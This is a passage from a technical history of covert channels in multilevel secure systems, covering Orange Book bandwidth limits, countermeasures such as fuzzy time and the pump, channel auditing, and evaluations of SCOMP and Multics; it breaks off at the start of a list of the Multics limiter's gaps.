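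If the developer made every failed attempt to remove a directory take a full minute, the channel's capacity would fall to about 0.09 bits per second. The Center's rules allow everyone to ignore a channel below 0.1 bits per second, but the B2 requirements would still oblige the developer to document it and be able to audit the events behind it. Honest users who tried to remove a non-empty directory would also wait a minute for the error message.

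These are all storage channels. The rules have less effect on timing channels such as the processor-quantum channel, which the Center rated at between 5 and 300 bits per second on the fast workstations of the early 1990s. The upper figure is well above the "high" mark, but B2 does not require a developer to look for this channel. At B3 the developer has to find and measure it. Removing it would stop processes at different levels from sharing a processor in the usual way, and the Center considered auditing impractical for some timing channels. A system could therefore satisfy both the letter of the criteria and the Center's rules and still leak data faster than a terminal could display it.

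### Fixed limits or local ones

A fixed limit suits an evaluation that does not consider where a system will be used. Manufacturers design products before they know their customers, and the Department wanted to use the criteria to tell them what to build. A published figure gives designers a target, and buyers can use it to compare products or write it into a contract. It is also easy to check, because an evaluator who knows a channel's speed only has to compare it with the limit, and another evaluator can repeat the measurement. A threat analysis for each site takes more work, and its result depends more on who does it.

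There is also a case for tolerating some leakage through covert channels even when security designers allow none through overt ones. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* points out that people may use an overt path by accident, for example by leaving data where a process without clearance can read it, whereas a covert channel leaks a file only if somebody deliberately uses it to do so. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper on multilevel systems, notes that this may also take considerable skill, because sending a single bit may require a lot of processing. But the argument is weaker where the data is valuable enough to attract a capable attacker.

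The National Computer Security Center objected that no single figure can suit every site. For example, it would tolerate 10,000 bits per second for satellite images but suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for encryption keys. The acceptable rate also depends on the clearances of the people who share the machine. The Center thought that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a B2 system that held only secret and top secret data and could not leak anything below the secret level. The same rate could be unacceptable in an A1 system serving a wider range of levels.

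Some channels are also harder to use than their speed suggests. The processor-quantum channel can be hundreds of times faster than the upgraded directory channel, but background work disturbs it and the attacker has little control over how the system schedules processes. The Center judged it much less likely to be used than the directory channel, though a limit based on maximum speed would rank it as the greater threat.

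Finally, because channels run faster on faster hardware, a product that meets a fixed limit on one machine may exceed it on the next.

The guideline also fits poorly with the division of labour between evaluators and accreditors. Calling 1 bit per second acceptable in most environments is a judgement about environments, which evaluators were supposed to leave out. The Center recognised that a threat analysis at evaluation time would have to assume facts about a site that nobody had yet chosen, so it let accreditors set the limits.

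That answer is better reasoned than the fixed figures, but it makes more work for accreditors, who need the speed of every known channel and enough expertise to judge the risk from each one. The Department did promise them technical data from evaluations. The Center also advised developers to make any delays adjustable, so that administrators could change them for each channel if the system moved to different hardware or lost too much performance.

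## Slowing channels down: partitioning, delays, noise and the pump

The National Computer Security Center's rules tell developers to remove fast channels where they can and slow them where they can't. Moskowitz and Kang write the capacity of a channel in a form that shows the options:

*C* = max [*H(X)* − *H(X|Y)*] / *E(T)*.

Here *E(T)* is the average time a symbol takes. A designer can lengthen the symbols, which raises *E(T)*, or add noise, which raises *H(X|Y)*. If the sender's actions don't affect what the receiver observes, the capacity is zero. Each option reduces performance, and Moskowitz and Kang warn against ending up with "a secure brick".

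### Partitioning

Partitioning removes a channel by giving each security level its own share of a resource, as the repaired one-file disk did. Dividing memory or an internal table can waste space, but the National Computer Security Center found that designers could divide the names UNIX gives to its message queues and similar objects without a significant loss of performance. It also thought that keeping separate accounts for each level would be a fairly easy way to close the leak Lampson described, in which a service passes information through its bill.

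The shares have to stay fixed whatever the high processes do. If the system lends idle high memory to a low process and later takes it back, the low process can detect that a high process has become busy.

Security levels can't each have their own part of a memory bus, the path between processors and memory, but they can take turns using it. The Center describes a machine with several processors that normally runs whatever processes are waiting. In its "time-partitioned" mode, processes may run at the same time only if they have the same security level, so any signal through the bus reaches only processes already entitled to the data. This leaves all but one processor idle when the waiting processes all have different levels, but it wastes little processor time when they come in families at the same level. The Center suggests letting administrators switch the mode on and off.

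In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann extend partitioning to whole computers. They recommend building multilevel systems only from processors that each handle a single level, and argue that distributed systems are much easier to make both practical and secure. Millen recalls their related idea for a disk server that would share data between levels with no covert channels, which nobody built. He suggests, perhaps not seriously, that no sponsor wanted to give up the comforting belief that it couldn't be done.

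### Scheduling from low to high

A single processor can serve several security levels in turn without leaking information through the length of each turn. The system gives every process a fixed quantum and leaves the processor idle if the process finishes early, so the next process always starts on time. Hu and Mason, in *Lattice scheduler method for reducing the impact of covert-channel countermeasures*, a patent assigned to Digital Equipment Corporation, accept that this closes the channel but expect it to perform poorly because it wastes the leftover time.

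Fixed turns also leave a channel through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A high process can overwrite parts of the cache during its turn, and the low process that runs next can tell which parts by timing its own reads. Clearing the cache at every switch closes this channel, but each process then has to fetch its data from slow memory again.

Hu and Mason noticed that neither problem arises when the next process has a higher level than the last, because information may flow upward anyway. Their scheduler works as follows:

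1. It keeps a ring of fixed time slots and assigns each slot to a security class, meaning a level together with its categories.
2. When a slot begins, it runs the processes of the class that owns the slot.
3. If they finish early, it moves to a class that is allowed to read everything the last one could, and continues upward in this way.
4. If it reaches the top with time left, it runs an idle job or trusted system work until the slot ends. It may instead clear the cache and start up another path.

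If an unclassified process uses 3 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond slot, fixed turns waste the other 7. The lattice scheduler can give them to a secret process and then to a top secret one, without clearing the cache between them. It clears the cache only when the next slot goes to a class that may not see what the last process saw. The saving depends on which processes are waiting, since time left over in a top secret slot cannot go to a lower class, and neither "secret NATO" nor "secret nuclear" may inherit time directly from the other.

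Clearing the cache can leak in its own right, because on many processors it takes longer if the last program changed more of the contents. Time protection, the technique that Sison and colleagues formalised in 2023, deals with this. Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and colleagues had proposed it in 2019 and built it into seL4. It combines three measures:

- **Partitioning.** The system sorts memory pages into groups that occupy different parts of the larger caches, and gives each security partition its own groups and its own copy of the kernel.
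- **Flushing.** At each switch between partitions, it clears what it cannot divide, such as the smallest caches and the record of recent branches that the processor uses to guess what a program will do next.
- **Padding.** It makes every switch last a constant time, so the time spent clearing says nothing about the previous partition.

The result depends on hardware that lets the kernel clear all of this hidden state. In 2021, Nils Wistoff and colleagues added an instruction for doing so to an open-source RISC-V processor. Time protection doesn't stop two programs on separate processor cores from competing for the bus, because software can't divide the bus exactly.

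### Where to put a delay

It is hard to decide where in the kernel to delay an error message. The National Computer Security Center traced one variable in the UNIX inode table through the code and found that it can be reached through five system calls and at least nine routes. If even one route has no delay, the channel still runs at full speed.

If the delay goes in the outermost code of each system call, the developer can choose the shortest sufficient delay for each one. But the information available there may not identify which channel is in use. The UNIX call *creat* returns the same error whether the table of open files or the table of inodes is full, although the two channels may need different delays. If the delay goes in an inner function that many calls share, one insertion covers them all, but the delay has to be long enough for the fastest call and so slows the others more than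 necessary.

Millen describes a blunter method that he had seen in use, a setting that adds a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call, so the developer doesn't have to find each route. By Millen's formula, adding one second to every call would cut the capacity of the inode table channel on Secure Xenix from 47.6 to about 0.5 bits per second. But a legitimate program that opened a hundred files would take a hundred seconds longer.

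### Adding noise

Assigning process identifiers at random almost eliminates the link between the sender's action and the receiver's observation. A designer can also randomize any other identifier that the system assigns in sequence.

Extra processes that alter the shared variable at random add noise to the channel but do not close it. They also delay the sender and receiver by running between them. Even if they slowed the inode table channel by 75%, about the most that Tsai and Gligor found, it would still carry about 12 bits per second, and the extra processes would use processor time continuously.

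Moskowitz and Kang show how the harm from noise can grow faster than its benefit. In their example, a database keeps copies of low data at higher levels, and a low user's update goes through only if every higher user votes to commit it. A high Trojan horse sends a 1 by voting to abort and a 0 by voting to commit. The low user sees only the result, so if another higher user votes to abort, a 0 arrives as a 1. This makes it a Z-channel like the one in the processor queue.

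The system could add noise by making each user abort at random with probability *p*. Suppose there are 13 users besides the sender and receiver. Without a Trojan horse, an update goes through only if all 15 commit, so it takes 1/(1 − *p*)^15 attempts on average.

| Chance that a user aborts | Capacity, bits per attempt | Average attempts for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.147 | 4.9 |
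| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

With 10% noise, the channel loses about 85% of its capacity, and honest users wait nearly five times as long. With 30% noise, the capacity is very small, but the database is of little use.

### Fuzzy time

The fastest hardware channels need a countermeasure with less overhead. In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu described one of these channels, between two processors that compete for the memory bus. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* analyses a version in which the high process either floods the bus with requests or makes none during each millisecond, and the low process counts how many of its own requests the memory completes. This gives 1,000 bits per second, ten times the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" rate, and Hu reported that attackers could go faster still. The receiver needs an accurate clock to divide its requests into milliseconds, so Hu proposed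 fuzzy time, a collection of techniques that make every clock available to a process noisy (Hu 1992). Digital used fuzzy time in its VAX security kernel, which it designed to meet class A1.

A program can tell time without the machine's time-of-day clock. Disks and terminals work at their own pace, so a program can use the moment when a disk finishes a request or a block of data arrives. The kernel therefore holds back timer interrupts, notices of finished input and output, and incoming data, and delivers them together at the next tick of a "fuzzy clock". The time between ticks varies randomly from 1 to 19 milliseconds. The kernel holds back outgoing requests in the same way, using separate ticks. Gray gives the average gap between ticks as 10 milliseconds and between the receiver's signals as 20, which makes sense if incoming and outgoing ticks alternate. The kernel also updates the time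 of day only at a tick and rounds it to a tenth of a second.

Fuzzy time slows the bus channel by cutting the receiver's readings from 1,000 a second to about 50. The sender can try to compensate by using many levels of bus traffic instead of two, but the information in a reading grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. Fuzzy time also puts the sender and receiver out of sync. Each processor has its own fuzzy clock, so the sender doesn't know when the receiver's readings begin and end, and one reading may cover parts of two signals.

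Digital's team wrote a sender and a receiver, ran them on the real system with fuzzy time on, and got less than 10 bits per second. On benchmarks with several programs running at once, fuzzy time used 5–6% of processor time. This overhead was small, given that fuzzy time cut the bus channel's rate more than a hundredfold and slows every timing channel that relies on a clock.

### How much leaks through fuzzy time

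Hu stated that the channel's bandwidth was below 10 bits per second. Gray objected that the test could not show this. A working attack that sends *n* bits per second proves that the capacity is at least *n*, but a cleverer attacker might send data faster.

Calculating the true capacity was very hard. The count in one reading depends on when the last tick came, so the analyst has to consider whole sequences of signals instead of one signal at a time. A sender who can start or stop flooding every millisecond has 2^100 possible patterns in a tenth of a second, and the capacity is the maximum over every way of assigning probabilities to them. Hu told Gray that his team had thought the problem intractable, and Gray's own attempts also failed. Gray called it an open problem and said he thought fuzzy time was an excellent idea.

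*On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* (Gray, 1993) calculates an upper bound on the channel's capacity. The capacity depends on what the analyst assumes about the attackers' environment, and Gray showed that the weakest of these assumptions gives a capacity at least as high as any of the others. An upper bound is what an evaluator needs, though this one may overstate the leak.

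In the same year, Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy time system with an average of 20 milliseconds between incoming ticks, as in the VAX kernel, and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. He suggested redesigning the scheduler to close or reduce the channels he had analysed, so this channel may not use the bus. His figure and Hu's are far above the 1 bit per second considered acceptable in the Orange Book.

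Fuzzy time also does little against a sender that signals slowly, because random clock errors matter less over a longer interval. In Gray's illustration, a request takes 1 microsecond on a quiet bus and 2 on a busy one. To send a bit, the high process either floods the bus for a whole second or leaves it quiet, while the receiver counts how many of its own requests finish. The receiver knows the time only to about a tenth of a second, but the two possible counts differ by a factor of two, so it is very unlikely to misread the bit. Two programs can pass about one bit per second this way without any clever coding.

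Gray also lists costs that the 5–6% figure leaves out:

- Programs that control machinery in real time may not be able to run without an accurate clock.
- Each request to a disk waits for a tick on the way out, and the reply waits for another on the way back. The benchmarks measured total work done, so they don't show how much this slows a database.
- The kernel needs more than 1,400 random bits per second for every fuzzy clock. The VAX designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator to keep up, and an attacker who could predict its output would recover much of the lost accuracy.
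- High processes cannot read low data quickly. If they could, a low process might mark each of its ticks in shared memory, and the sender would be synchronised again.

Fuzzy time works only if the designer finds every clock, which is harder on some machines. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) examined whether the VAX method would carry over to cloud computing, where strangers' virtual machines share hardware. This was unclear because the x86 processors common there have a cycle counter that programs can read. Web browsers have a similar problem, because a page without an accurate clock can still time events by watching video subtitles that change every millisecond.

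### Noise with a known capacity

Gray proposed probabilistic partitioning, an alternative that he could analyse exactly. Special hardware connects each processor to the bus. Every 10 milliseconds, at the tick of a central clock, a random number generator puts the bus into one of two modes. In "insecure" mode, the processors compete for the bus as usual. In "secure" mode, each can use the bus only during its own fixed time slice, so the high process has no effect on the low one.

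Gray assumed that the receiver could distinguish 100 levels of bus traffic in an interval. If the bus is always in insecure mode, the capacity is 100 × log₂ 100, or about 664 bits per second. If it is in insecure mode for only a fraction *r* of the intervals, the capacity is very nearly 663*r*. The designer can therefore set the capacity to any value down to zero by choosing *r*.

Reaching a low capacity can leave much of the bus idle, though. A capacity of 1 bit per second requires an *r* of about 0.0015, or three insecure intervals in 2,000. If only one of a machine's four processors needs the bus, it could use the whole bus without the countermeasure but gets barely more than a quarter with it. Even at 10 bits per second, its share is only about 26%. If all four processors are busy, they lose almost nothing, since the bus is in constant use in either mode.

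Probabilistic partitioning lets programs keep an accurate clock and uses 100 random bits a second, but it protects only the bus. Fuzzy time needs no special hardware and slows every channel that depends on the same clocks. Gray suggested that designers might combine the two methods.

### The pump

Some systems cannot work without a channel from high to low. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a payroll program. A low part keeps each employee's hours, and a high part calculates the pay. The low part requests the calculation, waits for a "done" reply, and then resets the hours to zero for the new week. A Trojan horse in the high part can send a message to the low part by varying how long it takes to reply.

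Sushil Jajodia and Boris Kogan proposed a filter that immediately sends the low part an empty reply, whatever the high part does. The low part then resets the hours without waiting, so the system has to keep old versions of them for the high part to read. This closes the channel, but the low part gets no confirmation that its request arrived. If the request is lost, or if the system runs out of space and deletes the old hours before the high part reads them, the employee's pay will be wrong.

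Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a trusted go-between, the pump, which sends real acknowledgements but disguises their timing:

1. The low system sends a message to the pump.
2. The pump stores the message in its buffer and acknowledges it after a random delay. The low system can then send the next one.
3. The pump delivers the message to the high system and keeps its copy until the high system acknowledges it.

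The acknowledgement in step 2 means only that the pump has the message, but the low system can rely on it because the pump keeps each message until the high system has received it.

The random delay depends on a moving average of how long the high system has recently taken to acknowledge messages. This lets information about the high system reach the low one, but it also keeps the two sides at about the same speed, so the buffer seldom fills. If the delay ignored the high system's speed, a fast low system would soon fill the buffer and have to wait for space. Each wait would end when the high system took a message, so the high system could again signal to the low one by choosing when to take messages.

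To illustrate the averaging with invented numbers, suppose the high system takes 10 milliseconds to acknowledge a message, and a Trojan horse can stretch this to 20. If the low system saw these times directly, the capacity would be 69 bits per second. Now let the pump average the last 30 times and draw its delays from an exponential distribution, a common model of random waits, with that average as its mean. Slowing one message raises the average by only a third of a millisecond, which no receiver could notice because the delays themselves typically vary by 10 milliseconds. The Trojan horse has to slow about 30 messages in a row, and the receiver has to add up about 60 delays to see the effect, so this attack sends roughly one bit per second, with some errors. As with Hu's test, such a crude attack gives only a lower bound on the capacity.

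Moskowitz and Kang claim that the pump lowers the covert channel's capacity without sacrificing performance, but in describing its design they limit this claim to cases where the low and high systems respond at about the same speed. If the high system is much slower, the pump slows the low system to match, as any reliable connection eventually must. The designer can also change the distribution of delays to suit a stricter or looser limit on leakage. The Naval Research Laboratory later developed the idea into the Network Pump, which serves many senders and receivers at once and so must also share its capacity fairly among them.

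### The methods compared

| Method | Effect on the channel | Main cost | What the sender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning in space | Removes it | Idle space | Nothing through that resource |
| Fixed slots and lattice scheduling | Removes the processor-quantum channel; clearing the cache closes that channel too | Idle time in high slots | Use the bus from another processor |
| Time protection | Closes channels through caches and similar hidden state that the kernel can divide or clear | Less cache for each partition; slower switches | Use the bus from another core |
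| Delays on errors | Lengthen one symbol | Rare waits for honest users | Use the slow symbol less often; there is no noise to average out |
| Random identifiers | Reduce it to a negligible rate | Negligible | Little, unless there are few identifiers |
| Extra processes | Cut the rate by up to about 75% | Processor time | Repeat the message |
| Fuzzy time | Cut the bus channel from over 1,000 to under 10 bits per second in Hu's test | 5–6% of processor time; slower replies; no accurate clock | Hold each signal longer, so that clock errors average out |
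| Probabilistic partitioning | Sets the bus channel's capacity to a chosen value, including zero | Less of the bus for a lone busy processor; special hardware | Repeat the message until it meets an insecure interval |
| The pump | Smooths and randomises the timing of acknowledgements | Small if both sides run at similar speeds | Slow many messages in a row to shift the average |

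## Auditing channels instead of removing them

When removing or slowing a channel is impractical, a developer can leave it open and record its use. Recording doesn't stop a leak, but it may deter people who expect the log to expose them. Trusted systems had to keep an audit log anyway. The Department of Defense wanted administrators to be able to trace actions that affect security to whoever was responsible, and to choose which events to record, because a log of everything would be expensive to keep and hard to analyse.

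The Orange Book required a B2 system to be able to record events that could be used to exploit a known covert storage channel, but it did not require anyone to turn the recording on. The National Computer Security Center conceded that this limits the value of auditing as a deterrent.

Even a complete log may lead investigators to the wrong person. If a Trojan horse in an officer's text editor sends the data, the log will contain the name of the officer, who knows nothing about it. The user running the receiver is then the better suspect.

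### What the log has to contain

The Center wanted audit data to identify each use of a channel, or at least the type of channel, along with the sender and receiver. Detection also had to be certain. Users who could bypass the audit could leak data unnoticed, and false alarms from innocent work would prevent administrators from telling spies from ordinary users.

In principle, it is enough to record every call that alters or reveals a channel's variable, together with the variable's name. But the audit records of the time had no field for the variable. They held the process, the object, the security levels of both, the type of call, and whether it succeeded or returned an error.

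Take the shared disk described earlier, with room for only one file. A high process creates a file to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0, and a low process reads the bit by trying to create one. Both then delete whatever they created. The log would contain these entries:

| Log entry | Purpose on the channel | What the entry reveals by itself |
|---|---|---|
| High process creates a file: success | Sends a 1 | Nothing unusual |
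| Low process tries to create a file: "disk full" | Receives a 1 | The process learned that the disk was full |
| Low process creates a file: success | Receives a 0 | Nothing unusual |
| Either process deletes a file: success | Prepares for the next bit | Nothing unusual |

In the audit log, only the disk-full error is evidence that the channel is being used, and only if nothing except a full disk can cause it. About half the bits in a random message produce no error, and no log entry identifies the sender. The call that creates files both uses disk space and shows whether any is left, so a successful call could come from a sender, a receiver or a program that isn't using the channel.

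### Shieh and Gligor's objections and remedy

Shieh and Gligor (1990), in *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, argued that an audit system built to meet only the minimum Orange Book requirement would miss many uses of covert channels and would need major design changes. The Center adopted much of their analysis in its handbook and judged most of the problems to be fundamental and common to most operating systems.

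An auditor may be unable to tell which of two processes is sending, because a call may do different things depending on its arguments and the state of the system, as file creation does in the example. A multilevel policy allows information to flow upward but not downward, so the auditor may not know whether the processes are breaking the rules.

Auditing is also difficult because several channels may share one call, which lets a pair of programs disguise a message. Suppose a call needs a free entry in table A and then one in table B, and returns a different error depending on which table is full. The programs keep table B full. The sender fills table A to send a 1 and leaves room in it to send a 0. When the receiver makes the call, the error "A is full" means 1, and "B is full" means 0 because the call got past table A.

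The message 10110 then produces the errors A, B, A, A, B. An auditor who examines each channel separately finds that every recorded result for each table was "full". Identical signals carry no information, so each channel appears to carry only noise. The order of the two errors encodes the message, and an auditor has to keep extra information to find it.

Shieh and Gligor solved this by adding the channel's variable to the audit records, including those of successful calls. In the disk example, an analyst could then match the high process's changes to the free space with the low process's attempts to use it. They built an audit tool for Secure Xenix, which had been running since July 1989, and reported that it detected all use of covert storage channels without false alarms. Shieh and Gligor (1996) later described an audit system with a mechanism that collects the richer records and a separate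 tool that analyses them.

A perfect score is a strong claim to base on the designers' own experiments with their tool on one operating system. It also cannot extend to channels that nobody has found, because developers have to know which variable a channel uses before they can record it. An independent check would resemble DeJong's (1995) *A study of covert channels in a trusted UNIX system*, which examined Trusted Solaris 1.1, a B1 system whose developers did not have to look for covert channels. He identified storage channels in databases that the system shares between levels, wrote programs to exploit them, and searched the audit trails for evidence that an administrator could use. The Center likewise wanted developers to test the ability to audit channels, along with the measures that remove or slow them.

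### How much leaked, but not what

An auditor who knows that two programs are using a channel can estimate the actual rate from the log. If a low process tested the disk 1,200 times in ten minutes, and each test had two possible results, it received at most 2 bits per second and 1,200 bits in all. That rate may be far below the channel's capacity, and the total limits how much damage the auditor has to assume.

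Auditors usually cannot tell from the log what the message was. A Trojan horse can encrypt the data before sending it, and the Center warned that an auditor cannot distinguish real information from noise in the log. Investigators can therefore show that two programs signalled to each other, but not that a secret left the system.

### Events that happen too often

Audit works best for events that honest programs rarely cause. Loepere's Multics working paper *Covert Channel Analysis* (1984) gives the full disk as a good example. A user who finds a disk full doesn't usually ask for space on it again straight away, so a run of failed requests from one user looks suspicious. Page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in memory, are a poor candidate. A sender can signal by causing many of them to slow the system down, but every busy program causes them too. Recording them all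 could make the system "uselessly slow" and would still not reveal which ones carried a message.

The Orange Book's claim that auditing channels would not hurt performance is plausible only for rare events. The Multics plan allowed developers to audit a channel of between 10 and 100 bits per second if they did not remove or slow it. If the channel ran at between 1 and 10 bits per second, they could instead describe it in the security administrator's manual, so that administrators could check programs for attempts to use it.

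Most timing channels on shared hardware fail Loepere's test. Two programs can signal each other by competing for the memory bus through ordinary memory accesses, without calling the operating system, so the kernel has nothing to record. Even if the hardware reported each access, writing the log entry would take more memory accesses than the event it recorded. The Center concluded that auditing such channels was impractical.

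Noise also makes a channel harder to audit. The Center thought an attacker might prefer a noisy channel through process identification numbers over the noiseless upgraded directory channel, because an auditor is more likely to correctly detect use of the directory channel.

### Audit in commercial systems

IBM's security manual *AIX Version 7.2* explains how developers should handle covert channels in Trusted AIX, the multilevel version of its UNIX system. Every audit entry includes a reason, such as a success, a failed access check or a "potential covert channel". The last reason means only that someone could have used the event to pass data.

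The manual's guidelines do not allow channels above 100 bits per second. Channels between 0.1 and 100 bits per second may exist when absolutely necessary, but the system should detect and audit their use whenever possible. Below 0.1 bits per second, there is no special need to detect use. The guidelines omit the Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second, so audit has to cover channels whose speeds differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The manual notes that even 10 bits per second amounts to 4,500 bytes an hour, and urges developers to keep every channel as slow as they can.

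One of the manual's examples is a printing service that lets users list all their own print jobs by name, including those submitted at a higher level. A high process can therefore put secret data in a job name, and a low process run by the same user can read it from the list. The fix is to show only jobs that the low process is cleared to see, perhaps with a notice that other jobs exist. The notice is still a channel, though a much smaller one, and the manual suggests auditing it because the notice will probably appear rarely in normal use.

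According to the manual, auditing can also detect a channel that uses a shared pool of buffers, but simple auditing is likely to fail for a shared database. The time needed to add an entry depends on the size of the database, so a sender can signal by adding and removing entries while a receiver times its own additions. Honest users routinely perform the same operations.

Another UNIX product made auditing depend on a covert channel's speed. Santa Cruz Operation's *Auditable events* (1999) lists two covert channel events, which only the Enhanced Security version of UNIX System V Release 4.1 recorded. One is for auditing channels above a threshold, and the other is for auditing every occurrence above it. If such a threshold applies to each channel separately, a Trojan horse can stay below it by spreading a message over several channels.

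### Looking for patterns

Logs of single events cannot expose most timing channels, so later researchers looked for statistical patterns. In 2007 Steven Gianvecchio and Haining Wang examined the gaps between network packets. In ordinary traffic, these gaps have a typical mixture of variety and repetition, and encoding a message in them tends to disturb that mixture. Gianvecchio and Wang used entropy to detect the disturbance.

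Even a small false alarm rate can make such a test hard to use every day. Suppose a network produces 10,000 samples a day, one of which contains a covert message, and the test wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it always catches the real one, it will also raise about 100 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine.

In 2014 Jie Chen and Guru Venkataramani applied a similar idea to channels inside a processor. Their design, CC-Hunter, adds hardware that counts how often one program delays another on a shared part, such as the memory bus. A sender that signals by flooding the bus causes recurring bursts of these delays. For shared caches, CC-Hunter looks for a repeating pattern in which two programs displace each other's data.

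Hardware of this kind would weaken the Center's conclusion that auditing channels through shared hardware is impractical. But an attacker who knows how the detector works can make the sender's signals less regular. That would slow the channel, though experiments on a fixed set of attacks can't show by how much.

### Leaks that finish first

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The Center illustrated this with the satellite images and encryption keys mentioned earlier. The image system holds 10,000 images of about 2.1 million bits each and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. One image takes about three and a half minutes to leak, and the whole collection would take 24 days. The Center thought that an auditor who read the logs afterwards would very probably notice a leak that long. But if somebody reads the logs only once a week, a spy could take about 2,900 images before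 the first reading.

In the second case, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key used for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, the rate below which the Orange Book's guideline did not ask for audit, leaks the key in under 11 minutes. The Center doubted that reviewing the log later would catch such a short operation, and thought that auditing during the session was even less likely to catch it.

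A B3 system must raise an alarm when suspicious events accumulate, but this should help only if the threshold is very low. Suppose the 64-bit key leaks through the full-disk channel and the alarm sounds at the twentieth "disk full" error. About half the bits cause an error, so by then the receiver will have around 40 bits. The missing 24 bits leave about 17 million possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all.

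## Channels found in SCOMP, Multics, Trusted Xenix and the VAX security kernel

Developers applied these methods to four systems. Honeywell's SCOMP earned class A1. Trusted Xenix, a version of UNIX, and Honeywell's Multics earned B2. Digital designed its VAX security kernel for A1 but never sold it. Only the Multics record includes a count of channels by speed.

### SCOMP

Honeywell asked for an evaluation of SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, a combined hardware and software system, in the last quarter of fiscal year 1982, according to the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*. *Analysis of a kernel verification* (Benzel, 1984) describes it as the first commercially available operating system with a formal verification. By 1985 it was the first system with an A1 rating, according to *Trusted software verification* (1985).

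The developers verified the kernel with the Hierarchical Development Methodology, a way of specifying software formally in layers. Flow analysis of the specification left the 68 unproved formulas mentioned earlier, 14 of which pointed to covert channels. The figure of 14 comes second-hand from the National Computer Security Center's 1993 handbook. It counts flows in the specification, several of which may belong to one channel. It also doesn't include the channels' speeds, so it can't be used to compare SCOMP with the Orange Book's limits. Class A1 required Honeywell to use formal methods in its analysis, to determine each channel's maximum speed by measurement or engineering estimate, and to justify every channel it kept.

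Besides the kernel, SCOMP's TCB included programs that have to break the flow rules to do their work, such as one that lowers a file's classification on an officer's orders. Flow analysis of the kernel's specification would not reveal a channel inside one of these programs. *Trusted software verification* is a case study of them, written when researchers knew much less about verifying such programs than about verifying kernels.

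### The search in Multics

Multics began in 1965 as a joint project of MIT, Bell Labs, General Electric and the US Air Force. Honeywell acquired it in 1971 and added mandatory policy in 1976, so the developers searched for covert channels in a design that predated the policy. A large installation had up to six processors and served three or four hundred people.

In *Multics Technical Bulletin MTB-662*, the Multics Project's developers judged that B2 described the system best, but warned that several problems would leave it in class C unless corrected. The evaluation began in December 1982 and ended with a B2 rating in June 1986, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986).

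The developers searched for covert channels by brainstorming. Loepere describes people who knew the system's internals meeting to go through its mechanisms one by one. Each person proposed ways to signal through a mechanism, and the others pointed out flaws in the ideas. The team listed the ideas that survived, then checked whether each channel really existed, how hard it was to use, how fast it might run and how to deal with it.

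This was a reasonable use of expert knowledge, but it was the kind of ad hoc method the Center later told evaluators to reject. Honeywell submitted its formal analysis in May 1985, five months after Loepere's bulletin. In their account of the covert channel requirement, the evaluators do not name the method behind this analysis or mention a second search by another method.

### What Honeywell found

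The analysis listed 47 candidates, of which 37 were storage channels, 4 were timing channels and 6 were not covert channels. B2 did not require Honeywell to look for timing channels. Honeywell estimated the maximum speed of every channel, assuming the fastest processors available for Multics. The evaluators reported the storage channels in these groups.

| Estimated speed | Storage channels | What Honeywell did |
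|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | 10 | Closed them, or added noise to move them into a lower group |
| 10 to 100 | 8 | Audited them or moved them into a lower group |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | Audited or documented them |
| Under 1 | 11 | Ignored them |
| "Privileged" | 2 | Documented them |
| "Generic" | 1 | Closed it |

Presumably, only administrators or trusted programs could use the privileged channels. The Center's handbook does not count these channels as a threat, because administrators have better ways to leak data.

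Of the 34 channels that Honeywell placed in a speed group, 23 could run faster than 1 bit per second before treatment and 10 could exceed 100. Fast storage channels were therefore not rare, even in a system whose builders had cared about security for twenty years.

Honeywell treated the Multics channels according to the rules in Loepere's bulletin, which were looser than the Orange Book's guideline. The guideline recommended that a system be able to audit any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second, but Honeywell ignored channels below 1 bit per second. Honeywell also allowed channels of up to 10 bits per second to remain with only a note in a manual. Multics still received its B2 rating, which confirms that evaluators did not require B2 systems to meet the guideline.

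### A limit on all channels at once

Honeywell closed some Multics channels by forbidding an operation. For instance, a process cannot use the file system to find out whether an object exists if mandatory policy denies it all access to that object. Honeywell audited events that were already slow, such as filling a whole disk pack or attaching a shared tape drive. The evaluators expected any large leak through these events to produce enough audit messages for an administrator to notice it on opening the log.

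Honeywell made little use of separate delays for individual channels. The evaluators explained that channel speeds were hard to estimate reliably and that a general limiter was simpler. Their example was a mailbox shared by processes at several security levels. A low process cannot read high messages, but it can see how much space the mailbox takes up, which changes as a high process adds or removes messages. Forbidding changes in size would make mailboxes useless, and a fixed delay after each change would mostly slow down honest users.

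The limiter works as follows:

1. Each potential covert channel event, such as adding a page to the mailbox, adds one to a counter for the process that caused it.
2. After every 100 events, the system checks how long they took.
3. If they took less than a second, the system writes an audit message and delays the process until its average rate falls below 10 events per second.

A process that caused 100 events in half a second would have to wait about nine and a half seconds. An administrator can adjust both thresholds. All the channels share one counter, so a Trojan horse gains nothing by spreading a message over several of them. This deals with the aggregation problem that the Orange Book left out. Below the threshold, the only extra work is adding to the counter and occasionally checking the time.

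The evaluators concluded that no process could send more than 100 bits per second through any combination of these channels. That is true only if each event carries at most one bit, but a sender can also signal by doing nothing. Suppose it changes the mailbox's size to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, while the receiver checks the size 200 times a second. A random message then needs an average of 100 events per second but carries 200 bits. If the receiver could check 1,000 times a second, the best code would use an event in a tenth of the intervals and carry about 470 bits per second. Two programs might not have been able to keep up this pace on the hardware of the time, but the limiter would not have stopped them.

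The limiter has other gaps:

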